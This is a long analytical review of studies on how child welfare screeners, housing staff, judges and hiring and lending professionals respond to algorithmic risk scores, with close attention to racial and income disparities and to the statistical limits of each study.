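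De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that the tool did not affect racial disparities, which is a stronger claim than their data support. For flagged referrals, their estimate suggests that the racial gap narrowed after the tool was introduced, as in the study by Rittenhouse and colleagues, but it is too imprecise to rule out either no change or a substantial one. Because they had less than a third as many referrals as Rittenhouse and colleagues and used a strict 1 percent standard for significance, they could easily have missed a 6-point change in the top band.

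The researchers also examined income by comparing neighbourhoods where at least a fifth of households were poor with all others. Before the tool, staff screened in 66 percent of referrals from poorer neighbourhoods and 61 percent from the rest. Afterwards the rates were 58 and 57 percent, so the gap almost vanished. But the adjusted analysis found no significant effect of the tool, so it is unclear whether the tool narrowed the gap. The analysis also found no sign that staff overrode the tool more readily for richer or poorer areas.

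### Workers compared with the tool on its own

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares workers' decisions with a hypothetical policy of letting the tool decide, by investigating every child with a score of 15 or more and no others. That policy would have screened in 71 percent of Black children and 51 percent of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The actual gap when workers used the tool was 9 percentage points.

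In April 2022, the county told the researchers that their data had errors in identifying children and open cases, and supplied better data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated every calculation in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*. The main result, that workers reduced the racial disparity, still held. The tool alone would have screened in 67.9 percent of Black children and 50.0 percent of white children, while workers with the tool screened in 50.2 and 43.1 percent.

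Two other results changed when the data were corrected. In the original paper, the overall screen-in rate rose by about 10 points after the county introduced the tool, but the corrected data showed almost no change. The tool had also seemed more accurate than the workers, by 51.0 to 46.5 percent, but after the correction the workers were more accurate, by 50.4 to 48.4 percent. The researchers concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate. The selective labels problem made their accuracy measure unreliable in any case.

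To find out why workers' decisions had a smaller gap, the original team watched and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors in July 2021. Five of the 13 workers said they did not use the score as a starting point. Many thought it was too high for families with long records in public systems and too low for families who could pay for private care. One screener wanted to close a referral with a score of 20 because the child was already in custody and a home investigation would be no use. Some workers said that people report Black families for trivial reasons, and that they took this into account. Others said they never considered race.

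These accounts are plausible, but the interviews took place three years after the decisions in the data, when the county was using a different model. The researchers also showed the workers figures on racial gaps before asking for their thoughts, which may have encouraged them to find flattering explanations.

The gap would also shrink if staff sometimes departed from the tool at random. Suppose they followed its 15-point rule for half of all referrals and tossed a coin for the rest. The coin would screen in both groups at the same rate, so the 17.9-point gap would fall to about 9 points without anyone correcting a bias. A gap smaller than the tool's is therefore weak evidence of good judgment. Workers may have known which high scores were misleading, as the study of the technical fault suggests, or they may have ignored some useful information. The gap in screen-in rates alone cannot distinguish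 these explanations, so researchers would have to compare children in equal danger.

### Did the tool or the workers narrow the gap?

Most of the apparent conflict disappears when the comparisons are side by side. Each figure is the percentage-point gap in screen-in rates between Black children or referrals and the comparison group. The studies select and count cases differently, so each row is best read on its own.

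| Study | Workers before the tool | Workers with the tool | Tool alone (never used) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rittenhouse and colleagues, referrals, 2010–2019 | 10.9 | 7.6 | – |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues, referrals, 2015–2017 | 9 | 9 | 15 |
| Cheng and colleagues, children, 2015–2018 | 11.3 | 9 | 20 |
| Stapleton and colleagues, corrected data | 7.8 | 7.1 | 17.9 |

The claim that the tool reduced the gap is based on the first two columns, and the claim that workers reduced it is based on the last two. Both can be true, because the first is about a real change in 2016 and the second is about an automated system the county never used and says it never intended to use. For a county deciding whether to give its screeners a score, the relevant comparison is with screeners who have none. The tool-alone figures matter to a county considering automation, or a default so strong that staff rarely override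 it.

The main disagreement is over the first two columns, where the drop ranges from nothing to 3.3 points. Cheng and colleagues doubted that the drop could be credited to the tool, given the other changes and the lack of a randomized trial. They suggested that workers might have reduced the gap on their own, or that the tool might have made workers think about their biases. Later work by Rittenhouse and colleagues makes it more likely that the new system helped, because they had many more referrals and found the largest and most lasting change where the default applied. But the corrected data from 2015 to 2018 show a drop of only 0.7 points, so the overall effect may well have been smaller than their main estimate.

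Workers still contributed to any improvement the tool brought, because the default works through supervisors, who could reject it and often did. Cheng and colleagues found that supervisors closed the referrals of 21 percent of flagged children. That is lower than the county's own figure, partly because the researchers counted children and used corrected scores. The county introduced the default and the score at the same time, and nobody has separated their effects there.

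## What have other child protection agencies found?

A county in Colorado has tested a score much like Allegheny County's but without a default. Staff could see scores only for randomly selected families. Other researchers have studied a western county where only morning teams had a score, recorded team meetings in another part of Colorado, and compared investigations before and after 121 counties adopted predictive tools.

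### Fewer injuries without more investigations

The Colorado trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022. The economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills report it in *Better Together?*, last revised in February 2026. It took place in one of the state's largest counties, which is about 92 percent white and richer than the national average. Three or four teams of about five workers meet there each weekday morning to review new referrals, and they screen in about 30 percent.

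The trial randomly assigned each household to the score group or the control group the first time it appeared. For families in the score group, teams could open a screen that showed each child's score from 1 to 20, with the highest score most prominent. The screen showed no scores for control families. Families kept their assignment until the trial ended, even if someone reported them again. The analysis covers 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals. Using the tool was optional, but teams wrote down a score in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see one.

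The researchers measured harm by counting six kinds of visit in statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after the draw: injuries, urgent admissions, avoidable emergency visits, visits linked to drugs or alcohol, deliberate injuries, and visits that doctors coded as maltreatment. All six were rarer in the score group. Injury admissions were 21 percent lower, at about 0.13 per child compared with 0.17.

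The teams did not carry out more investigations overall, so the improvement probably came from choosing different families to investigate. Two other results support this. Children whose referrals the teams closed later suffered somewhat less harm if the team had seen a score. Investigators recorded an injury for 11 percent of the children they investigated in the score group, compared with 6 percent in the control group.

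The size of the benefit is uncertain. The fall in injuries is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level (p = 0.068). The effect on an index combining all six kinds of visit is just significant (p = 0.046), with a 95 percent confidence interval that runs from almost no effect to about twice the estimate. The researchers had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the way to combine them. The share of children with index values in the worst 1 percent fell from 1.5 to 0.6 percent (p = 0.004). This is the clearest result, but the researchers had not planned that test in advance either. They found no significant change in later referrals or in removals, although the trial was too small to detect even a large change in removals.

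### What the score changes in a team's discussion

Teams that saw the score did not investigate high-scoring children more often, so it is not obvious how the score helped. In both groups, the screen-in rate was about the same at every score. This may be partly because state law requires an investigation for some allegations and rules one out for others, whatever the family's history. Many high-scoring families were also already well known to the agency, which had investigated 30 percent of the children with the top score in the previous year.

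The model summarises a history that workers could already look up, and does not use the current allegation. The researchers suggest that this left the teams more time to think about what had changed, and the teams' notes give some support to this idea. With a score available, teams were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to use words about timing such as "new", "prior" or "immediate", both relative increases of about 7 percent. But the discussions did not change much. When the researchers tried to tell from the topics in the notes whether a team had seen a score, they reached an AUC of only about 0.55, barely better than chance.

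The benefits were concentrated in difficult cases. About half of the notes contained a question mark or a word such as "unclear", and nearly all the reduction in harm was among the children described in those notes. The same was true of referrals that took at least 15 minutes to discuss and of children with a recent hospital visit. The researchers cannot rule out that any number on the screen would have helped by reminding teams to consider the family's past.

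Teams in Douglas County, also in Colorado, were much harder to influence. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of 41 recorded meetings about 207 referrals. Some of the teams could see a risk score. The teams spent about 12 minutes on each referral, often with incomplete or contradictory information.

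The teams paid attention to very high and very low scores but ignored those in the middle. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". The screen also showed the percentage of children at each score who later left home. This could have helped with scores in the middle, but the teams discussed only the score itself.

The teams accepted a score when it matched their own view, but looked for reasons the tool might be wrong when it didn't. They said it gave too much weight to old records or to a parent's drinking, or could not take into account that a family already had a social worker. Some of these reasons were good. In Allegheny County, too, staff noticed risks that a faulty score did not reflect. But the Douglas County workers also misunderstood the tool. Some expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although the model did not use criminal records, so a worker might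 dismiss a high score by wrongly attributing it to a criminal record.

Eiermann and colleagues found no statistical link between the score and the decision, and only two cases in which a score changed the outcome. In both, the team had planned to close the referral and then saw a high score (16 in one case, 20 in the other). The researchers did not compare racial groups. But if a team's first view is harsher towards one group, and the team questions only the scores that conflict with that view, the harsher treatment will remain.

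These transcripts come from a larger randomized trial in Douglas County by Fitzpatrick and colleagues, first circulated in 2022 and published in 2025. Eiermann and colleagues report that teams with a score in that trial were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk referrals and no less likely to close low-risk ones. *Better Together?* reports that discussions also became slightly shorter. But the trial could not detect effects on what later happened to children, because the pandemic disrupted it and families could move between groups when someone reported them again.

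When teams saw the score may help explain why the two counties differ. In the first trial, a worker opened the score after someone had read out the allegation, and the team then discussed the case until everyone agreed. In Douglas County, teams were supposed to reach an initial view before looking at the score, so they would already have had a position to defend. No study has compared the two orders, so this explanation is a guess.

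### Would the score have done better alone?

Teams in the first trial did not follow the score closely, so children might have been safer if the score alone had determined the decisions. The researchers could not legally test this, so they simulated a policy of investigating the 30 percent of children with the highest scores.

They applied the rule to the control group. When the rule agreed with the staff's decision, they already knew what had happened to the child. When the staff had investigated but the rule would have closed the case, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without an investigation, which favours the rule. For children whom only the rule would have investigated, they calculated:

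Harm under the rule = max(y − R, H)

Here y is the child's actual score on the harm index, R is an assumed benefit from an investigation, and H is the lowest possible score, which a child with no relevant hospital visits receives. The researchers repeated the calculation for a range of values of R.

For realistic values of R, children did slightly better with staff who had the score than under the rule, but the difference was not statistically significant. The assumptions favoured the rule, so the rule is unlikely to have done much better than the staff, though the data do not show that it would have done worse.

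A less drastic option is to require an investigation only for very high scores. Among control children who scored 20 and whose referrals staff closed, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. (A standard deviation measures how much children typically differ from the average.) Among comparable children in the score group, it was only about 0.1 above. A default like Allegheny's might therefore have helped teams that had no score, but it would have added little for teams that already used one. The comparison covers few children, and the difference between the two groups falls just short of statistical significance at the 5 percent level (p = 0.070).

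### Did the racial gap narrow?

When the Colorado teams could not see the score, they investigated Black children nearly twice as often as other children with similar scores. Among children with below-median scores, the gap was 60 percentage points. When the teams could see the score, they investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children. Because a random draw decided which scores the teams could see, this result suggests a change in how staff responded rather than a difference in the families' risk.

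But the trial included only 170 Black children, or 3.6 percent of the sample. When the researchers divided them by trial group and by high or low score, the smallest of the four cells held as few as 23. Siblings share one decision, and the trial averaged 1.65 children per referral, so 23 children might represent only about 14 decisions. A few unusual families could account for much of a 60-point gap. Across all Black children, the screen-in rate fell by an estimated 13 points, but that estimate is also imprecise. The direction of the result stayed the same when the researchers defined race in other ways. They found no sign of extra harm to low-scoring Black children, but they could easily have missed it with so few children.

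In the control group, the harm index was higher for Black children, Hispanic children, girls and children in families that received food stamps. In the score group, these gaps were 50 to 80 percent smaller, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result for the four gaps together, but the researchers later found that this came from an error in how a statistical command handled their variables. Their revised analysis suggests that the score probably did not widen the gaps by ethnicity, sex or income, but it is less informative about race.

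A much larger study, *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024), covers more than a million investigations in 121 counties in eight states. Staff in these counties used predictive tools during investigations rather than at the earlier screening step. In 116 of the counties, the tool was Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback, which predicts whether the agency will confirm maltreatment again within 12 months and flags children with a risk above 50 percent. Usually, the caseworker then examines a flagged child's case in more depth and a supervisor reviews the file independently.

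Eiermann matched each investigation in the year after a county adopted an algorithm to similar ones from the same county in the year before, and compared how often they confirmed maltreatment. Confirmation can lead to anything from counselling to the loss of parental rights. The confirmation rate fell by 0.8 percentage points overall. Nationally, about one investigation in five confirms maltreatment, so this is a relative fall of about 4 percent.

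| Children investigated | Change in confirmed maltreatment, percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| White | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Black | −0.8 | 0.3 |
| Hispanic | −1.2 | 0.4 |
| Highest-risk tenth | +2.1 | 0.7 |

These results do not establish that the gaps narrowed, even though the falls for Black and Hispanic children are statistically significant and the fall for white children is not. The changes for Black and white children differ by only 0.3 points. If the two estimates are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 0.4, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The Hispanic–white difference is 0.7 points, with a standard error of 0.5.

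The study's own checks are another reason for caution. When Eiermann used only the third to tenth months after adoption, to give staff time to start using the tools, confirmations did not change for Black children and rose by 1.0 point for white children. If the Black–white gap narrowed in those months, it did so because agencies confirmed maltreatment for more white children. Eiermann also tested a false adoption date, one year too early. This test should have shown no effect, but confirmations for Hispanic children rose by 1.3 points. Changes as large as those in the table can therefore happen without a new tool.

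### How one gap can narrow while another widens

By contrast, the last row of the table shows that agencies confirmed maltreatment more often for the children at highest risk. These children were 1.4 times as likely as the average investigated child to come from a family that received public assistance. Eiermann concludes that the tools reduced intervention among minorities but increased it among the poor.

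The two changes can happen together even though Black families are more often poor. Suppose an agency investigates 1,000 Black children, 600 of them poor, and 1,000 white children, 400 of them poor. At first, staff respond to both race and poverty. Then a tool based on records of past contact with public services leads them to treat Black and white families with similar incomes alike but respond more strongly to poverty.

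| Confirmed maltreatment | Before the tool | After |
|---|---|---|
| Black and poor | 24% | 24% |
| Black and not poor | 20% | 14% |
| White and poor | 20% | 24% |
| White and not poor | 14% | 14% |
| **All Black children** | 22.4% | 20% |
| **All white children** | 16.4% | 18% |
| **All poor children** | 22.4% | 24% |
| **All other children** | 16.4% | 14% |

The racial gap falls from 6 points to 2, while the income gap grows from 6 points to 10. A county that compared only racial groups would miss the growth in the income gap.

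It is less clear whether this happened in the 121 counties, because Eiermann did not estimate the effect on poor families directly. The link to poverty comes from the make-up of the highest-risk group. That group is also approximate, because the companies do not release their scores and the study used a substitute model built on data from similar counties without a tool.

A rough calculation suggests that the effect on the income gap was small. Suppose 40 percent of all investigated children come from families on public assistance. In the highest-risk tenth, the share would then be 56 percent, so this group would contain 14 percent of all the poor children and about 7 percent of the others. If the confirmation rate rises by 2.1 points equally for poor and other children in this group, it rises by about 0.3 points among all poor children and 0.15 points among the rest, which widens the income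 gap by only about 0.15 points.

The estimates by risk level also fit poorly with the overall result. They average a rise of about 0.3 points across the ten risk groups, but the estimate for all children is a fall of 0.8 points. Eiermann matched each risk group separately, so the two figures need not agree exactly. But if the groups are of similar size, the figures should at least have the same sign.

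The Colorado simulation gives separate evidence that a score can create an income gap. Teams without the score investigated low-income and Hispanic children at rates similar to those for other children. Under the simulated rule, they would have investigated significantly more children in both groups, with no sign that this would have reduced harm more for either. In that county, then, it seems that staff discretion limited the income gap and the score limited the racial gap.

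Results may also differ between counties that use the same tool. Parker and colleagues (2022) studied Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback in several counties of one state. According to Haim and Vaithianathan's summary of the study, in the paper described below, intervention in poorer families increased in some counties, while disparities fell in others.

### Effects that fade

A large county in the western United States began giving its screening teams a score in December 2021. Because of a technical limit, the software could show the score in morning meetings but not afternoon ones. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) uses this accidental difference to study the tool. Its data run from October 2020 to September 2023 and contain about 130,000 observations, one for each child on each referral.

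They report modest effects, mainly for low-risk referrals. Teams that had the score screened in fewer low-risk referrals, and when they did screen one in, they were more likely to choose an informal assessment over a formal investigation. In the model with the most controls, the screen-in rate for "low" risk referrals was about 9 percentage points lower when teams used the tool. They found no matching rise for high-risk referrals.

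These effects were strongest in the first months and then faded, even though teams opened the score more often over time. The researchers suggest that staff may have learned what they could from the tool, or may have looked at the score but stopped acting on it. The tool's predictions may also have become less accurate after the pandemic. Staff would keep the benefit only under the first explanation.

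The study's design is weaker than its abstract suggests. The abstract describes a difference-in-differences comparison of 130,000 observations, but Haim and Vaithianathan explain in the limitations section that this comparison was impossible because unreliable timestamps kept them from identifying morning and afternoon meetings throughout the period. Their main regressions use 6,845 or about 22,800 observations. After the tool arrived, morning teams screened in 48 percent of children and afternoon teams 37 percent, but the two groups also handled different mixes of referrals, and nobody can tell whether the gap existed before the tool arrived.

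Some of the results also compare teams that chose to open the score with teams that did not, and those choices were not random. When the researchers instead compared referrals by whether the score was available, the screen-in rate for high-risk referrals rose by 8.5 percentage points relative to the rate for very low-risk ones. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the tool affected only low-risk cases.

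The study also does not show what happened to racial gaps. Its sample is much more diverse than the Colorado trial's, with at least 17 percent of the children recorded as Black, but the researchers used race only as a control variable and did not compare the tool's effects between racial groups. Race is also missing from the records of 44 percent of the children.

Other studies give mixed evidence on whether the benefits fade. In Allegheny County, part of the early improvement in accuracy disappeared. In the Colorado trial, the reduction in harm was similar for each of the first three quarters of the children to enter, and absent for the last quarter. But the researchers had little time to follow the last children, and all families became eligible for a score when the trial ended, so the benefit may not really have faded.

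Eiermann also looked for a longer-term benefit in the 121 counties, since agencies adopted these tools partly to prevent repeated maltreatment. The share of children with another confirmed finding within 12 months was 1.3 percentage points higher after adoption. The test with the false adoption date showed the same increase, so the tools probably did not cause it, but none of the checks showed a decrease. Parker and colleagues also found no reduction in repeat cases. Since late 2018, more places have dropped such tools than adopted them, usually because of doubts about their long-term value.

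### Why the results differ

The studies tested different arrangements as well as different tools. None of the screening teams below faced a default like Allegheny County's.

| Study | When staff see the score | What a high score triggers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Better Together?* | At screening, before the team's discussion | Nothing automatic | A team of about five, unanimously |
| Eiermann and colleagues | At screening, after the team's first view | Nothing automatic | A team, by consensus |
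| Haim and Vaithianathan | At screening, in morning meetings | A colour and a risk label | A supervisor and up to three caseworkers |
| Eiermann | During an investigation | In most counties, a deeper review and a supervisor's check | Caseworkers and supervisors |

The stage matters because staff have different information at each one. A screening team has a caller's account and some old records, so a summary of the family's history may add a lot. An investigator has also visited the home and talked to the child, so a score may add less, and any effect may come mainly from the extra review that a flag triggers. A change in confirmed findings also means something different from a change in investigations, because every family in the 121-county study had already been investigated.

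Defaults may explain why the high scores mattered most in Allegheny County but had no clear effect on screen-in rates in the Colorado trial. Without a default, a team could see a score of 20 and still close the referral if the allegation was weak. Even a label may have some influence. In the western county, Haim and Vaithianathan compared referrals just above and just below each boundary between risk categories. Crossing from "high" (orange) to "very high" (red) was associated with more investigations, although the underlying risk was almost the same. Most of the other boundaries made no difference.

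Group discussion can strengthen or weaken a score's effect. In the Colorado trial, the score narrowed some gaps in harm more when the team was larger, perhaps because colleagues notice different things, but team size was not randomly assigned. The transcripts from Douglas County show that a group can also agree on reasons to dismiss a score. A screener working alone might respond to a score differently than a team would.

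The studies also cover different populations. The study with the strongest design took place in a county with few Black families, while the studies with many Black children rely on before-and-after comparisons or do not compare groups. The national data also omit the names of counties with fewer than 1,000 reports a year, so Eiermann could study only 121 of the 335 counties that had used such tools, and these do not include small rural ones.

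The same developers were involved in much of this work. Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics, part of Auckland University of Technology, built the tool in the first Colorado trial and helped Douglas County build its own. Vaithianathan also helped build Allegheny's tool and co-wrote the study of morning meetings. Stanford Law School partly funded that study. Eiermann and colleagues did not help develop the Douglas County tool.

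Princeton University's Center for Health and Wellbeing funded the first Colorado trial, and the researchers registered their plans in advance. The developers supplied the scores and ran the random assignment, but their coding error disrupted it for some families. The researchers dropped 238 children whose assignment the software had overwritten, and adjusted the rest of the analysis for the number of siblings.

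## Does the same happen in courts, housing, hiring and benefit checks?

Allegheny County also uses a risk score to rank homeless people who need help with housing. Here a high score leads to help instead of an investigation, and strict rules give staff little freedom to depart from it. Researchers found no sign that the racial gap in this system shrank when the county adopted a fairer score. This suggests that staff discretion is not the only thing that can keep a fairer score from producing fairer results.

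### A fairer housing score and a lasting gap

Federal rules require local homelessness services to rank applicants with an assessment tool. Until August 2020, Allegheny County used the most common one, the VI-SPDAT, a 45-minute interview with questions on subjects such as drug use and mental illness. It then switched to the Allegheny Housing Assessment, which uses county records, but not race, to compute a score from 1 to 10. Three models estimate the chance that within 12 months the person will go to jail, enter hospital for a mental health or addiction problem, or visit an emergency room at least four times.

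*Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) compared 6,542 assessments of single adults from before and after the switch. The researchers counted clients as served if a housing provider enrolled them, though enrollment does not guarantee a home. One of the researchers, Rhema Vaithianathan, led development of the new score.

| | Black clients | White clients |
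|---|---|---|
| Average interview score before the switch (1–16) | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| Average computed score after the switch (1–10) | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| Enrolment rate before | 14.5% | 17.6% |
| Enrolment rate after | 19.5% | 23.3% |

Before the switch, providers enrolled Black and white clients with the same interview score equally often. The enrolment gap arose because white clients scored higher in the interview. The computed score removed that difference, and providers began to follow it in their decisions. When the researchers calculated the new score for earlier clients, it had no link to enrolment after they accounted for eligibility. After the switch, each extra point was associated with about a third higher odds of enrolment.

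Yet the gap in enrolment was 3.1 percentage points before the switch and 3.8 points after it. That change has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so the gap could have narrowed a good deal or widened. The switch also came five months after a pandemic stay-at-home order, which had led the county to change its housing programs. The fairer score therefore did not visibly close the gap, but the study cannot rule out that it had an effect.

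Under the old interview, white clients with a computed score of 9 or 10 were more likely to get a place than Black clients with the same score. This difference seemed to disappear after the switch, although regressions could not confirm it. The county's child protection score also seems to have affected the racial gap most at the highest scores.

### The substitute survey and the eligibility rules

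Much of the remaining gap was among people the county had few records on. Staff must give these clients a short survey made up of the most predictive questions from the old interview. They must also give it to people who have just moved to the county, have not lived there consistently or are fleeing domestic violence. The county then uses the higher of the survey score and the computed score.

The survey can therefore move a client up the ranking but never down. This makes sense when a computed score is low only because records are missing. But the two scores were unrelated among clients who had both, so taking the higher one raises clients' scores considerably. If each score were spread evenly from 1 to 10, clients would average 5.5 on either one and 7.15 on the higher of the two.

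White clients got this second chance about twice as often as Black clients. Staff gave the survey to 24.5 percent of white clients and 11.8 percent of Black clients, largely because the county had less data on white clients. The highest-score rule in child protection screening tends to expose Black families to investigation, while the similar rule here raised the scores of more white clients and helped them get housing.

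Among clients assessed by the survey, providers enrolled 30.0 percent of white clients and 15.4 percent of Black clients. Among clients not assessed by the survey, the published shares imply a gap of 1 to 2 points, which is small enough to be due to chance.

Eligibility rules may explain part of the difference because, although they are the same for everyone, they do not admit both groups at the same rate. The score ranks only people who qualify for a program, and many programs give priority to people who are chronically homeless or disabled. After the switch, 38.6 percent of white clients and 35.4 percent of Black clients counted as chronically homeless, and 93.9 percent of white clients and 91.0 percent of Black clients reported a disability. Black clients were slightly more likely to be veterans, which would tend to narrow the difference.

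Cheng and colleagues attribute the gap among surveyed clients at least partly to such factors, but their regressions offer only limited support for this. When they adjusted for eligibility, the estimated racial difference was no longer statistically significant, but mainly because the estimate became less precise, since its size hardly changed. With only 399 surveyed clients, the study is too small to show how much of the gap the rules explain.

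### Bail and sentencing

Judges have much more freedom than housing staff, and they have often used it to disregard risk scores. In 2011, Kentucky made risk scores part of every pretrial release decision. According to a study that Green and Chen summarise, the tool recommended immediate release without payment for 90 percent of defendants, but the actual rate rose only slightly, to 35 percent, and then gradually fell back towards its old level. The study found no effect on racial disparities.

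A statewide average can hide differences in how judges respond. Alex Albright's 2019 study of the same reform found that judges overrode the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same moderate score. Judges in whiter counties also changed their decisions more, which can widen the statewide gap even if each judge treats both groups alike. A comparison within counties would not show this second effect.

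In Virginia, judges receive a risk score when they sentence people for certain felonies. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied the score's introduction, and the Computing Community Consortium cites their finding that only some judges appeared to use it. Young people tend to score high because they reoffend more often, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges kept giving young defendants more lenient sentences than their scores implied.

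These judges may have agreed with the score's estimate of risk and still had a reason to depart from it, because sentencing has purposes besides preventing crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that Black defendants in the United States tend to be younger than white defendants, so a score that counts youth as a risk will tend to rate Black defendants as higher risk. A judge who makes allowances for youth may offset some of that difference, and a rule that forced judges to follow the score would bring it back. But judges can be lenient towards the young and still treat Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score, as other research on Virginia suggests they did.

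Judges also have good reason to disagree with courtroom risk scores. A systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found AUC values of only 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools. Few validation studies of such tools report calibration, so judges often cannot know whether a given score means the same risk for every group.

### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

The Kentucky and Virginia studies compare decisions across time, places or scores. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gives cleaner evidence because the judge saw the score in randomly chosen cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the first field trial of its kind in criminal justice. It tested the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used tool that rates the risk that a defendant will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent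 crime. The tool uses age and criminal history, but not race or sex. A separate formula turns the ratings into a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court that requires no deposit.

Court staff numbered the cases in order of arrival. The judge received the scores and the recommendation for even-numbered cases and decided the rest without them. The preliminary data cover 1,891 people and one judge. The table shows totals of the published counts.

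| Signature bonds | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 155 of 196 (79%) | 171 of 204 (84%) |
| Men | 550 of 747 (74%) | 534 of 744 (72%) |
| Non-white defendants | 325 of 447 (73%) | 325 of 441 (74%) |
| White defendants | 380 of 496 (77%) | 380 of 507 (75%) |
| All | 705 of 943 (75%) | 705 of 948 (74%) |

The score made almost no difference overall. The gap between women and men was 5.5 points without the score and 12 with it, while the racial gap fell from 3.9 points to 1.3. Both changes could easily be due to chance, since the margin of error is about 9 points for the first and 8 for the second. In a more detailed analysis, Imai and colleagues found what they call "potentially suggestive" evidence that the score made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men with high scores.

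If the wider gender gap is real, it may not be unfair. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research showing that tools can overstate women's risk of reoffending when they ignore sex. A judge who gives women more lenient terms than men with the same score may then be treating people of equal risk alike. However, the trial found only very weak evidence that women committed slightly more new violent crimes when the judge had the score.

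Members of the same team later used slightly updated interim data from the trial to examine whether the score made the judge more accurate (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*). The judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation in 30 percent of cases when the judge couldn't see it and 24.5 percent when the judge could. In most of these disagreements, the tool recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond.

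Measuring accuracy runs into the selective labels problem, because nobody knows how a defendant with cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. The researchers found that a randomized trial can get round this when the aim is only to compare the judge with and without the score. There are two kinds of error. A missed risk is a signature bond for someone who then misses court or commits a crime, and the records show these directly. An unneeded bail is cash bail for someone who would have caused no trouble, which the records cannot show. But random assignment gives both groups of cases the same expected share of trouble-free people. Any trouble-free person who did not get a signature bond must have got cash bail, so:

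Change in error rate = change in share of missed risks − change in share of trouble-free signature bonds

In the preliminary data on missed court dates, missed risks made up 23.1 percent of cases without the score and 23.3 percent with it. Trouble-free signature bonds made up 51.6 percent of cases without the score and 51.1 percent with it. The error rate therefore rose by about 0.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7 points. The full analysis also found no significant improvement. It found that automatically following the tool's recommendations would have produced more errors than the judge made, especially by imposing cash bail on people who did not need it.

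In this courtroom, the score had little influence and little measurable effect on racial gaps. The trial cannot show what happens when judges respond differently to a score, which mattered a great deal in Kentucky.

### Experiments with race and risk scores

Laboratory studies can isolate how people respond to a score, but they are less realistic. Green and Chen, whose online participants responded to a score differently depending on the defendant's race, also measured false positives, counting a risk estimate of at least 50 percent as a positive prediction. The false positive rate was 14.8 percent for participants who saw the score, 17.7 percent for those who did not, and 10.1 percent for the score alone. Among participants who saw the score, the rate was 18.3 percent for Black defendants and 9.0 percent for white defendants.

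The participants also had little idea how well they were doing. More confident people performed slightly worse, and participants' opinions of the score's fairness were unrelated to how fair it was on the cases they saw. This weakens a common defence of risk scores, that officials who use them will notice when the advice is unfair.

Other experiments have found less consistent effects of race. *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020) cites a similar online study by Dressel and Farid that found no effect of race on people's predictions. In Noti and Chen's experiment, the algorithm alone had larger racial gaps in its errors than people did in any version of the task, even though the people saw each defendant's race and the algorithm did not. Call screeners in Allegheny County also produced a smaller racial gap than their tool would have produced alone.

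### Hiring and lending with fair or discriminatory advice

Most laboratory participants have never made such decisions at work, but the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with people who do. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023 for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

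The researchers had 528 other people play the applicants. Adding up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes stood for job performance. Receiving money to invest and choosing how much of the proceeds to return stood for repaying a loan. Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

One third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI, which used age, education, income and an interview score. The rest saw grades from a "generic" AI, which also used gender and nationality. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and told those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

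Despite this warning, participants were equally likely to follow either AI, and they did not follow either very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps better, participants chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the grades.

The advice nevertheless changed who got chosen:

| | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
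| No AI | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | No clear preference | Bias remained |
| Generic AI | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The fair AI removed the preference for women, while the generic AI replaced it with a preference for men. So biased advice can reverse a gap even when people follow it only loosely. The fair AI did not reduce the nationality gap. This may be partly because advice with no information about nationality gives people no reason to revise their beliefs about it, as the theory of group-blind predictions suggests. That can't be the whole explanation, because by the same reasoning the gender gap would have remained.

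Gaudeul and colleagues also asked participants beforehand what kinds of applicant they preferred. These preferences still affected choices when people had advice from a fair AI, and the researchers conclude that people overrode the advice partly to suit their own tastes. But preferences affected their choices no more than they affected the choices of people who decided alone. The results don't support the fear that fair advice helps biased people discriminate more precisely.

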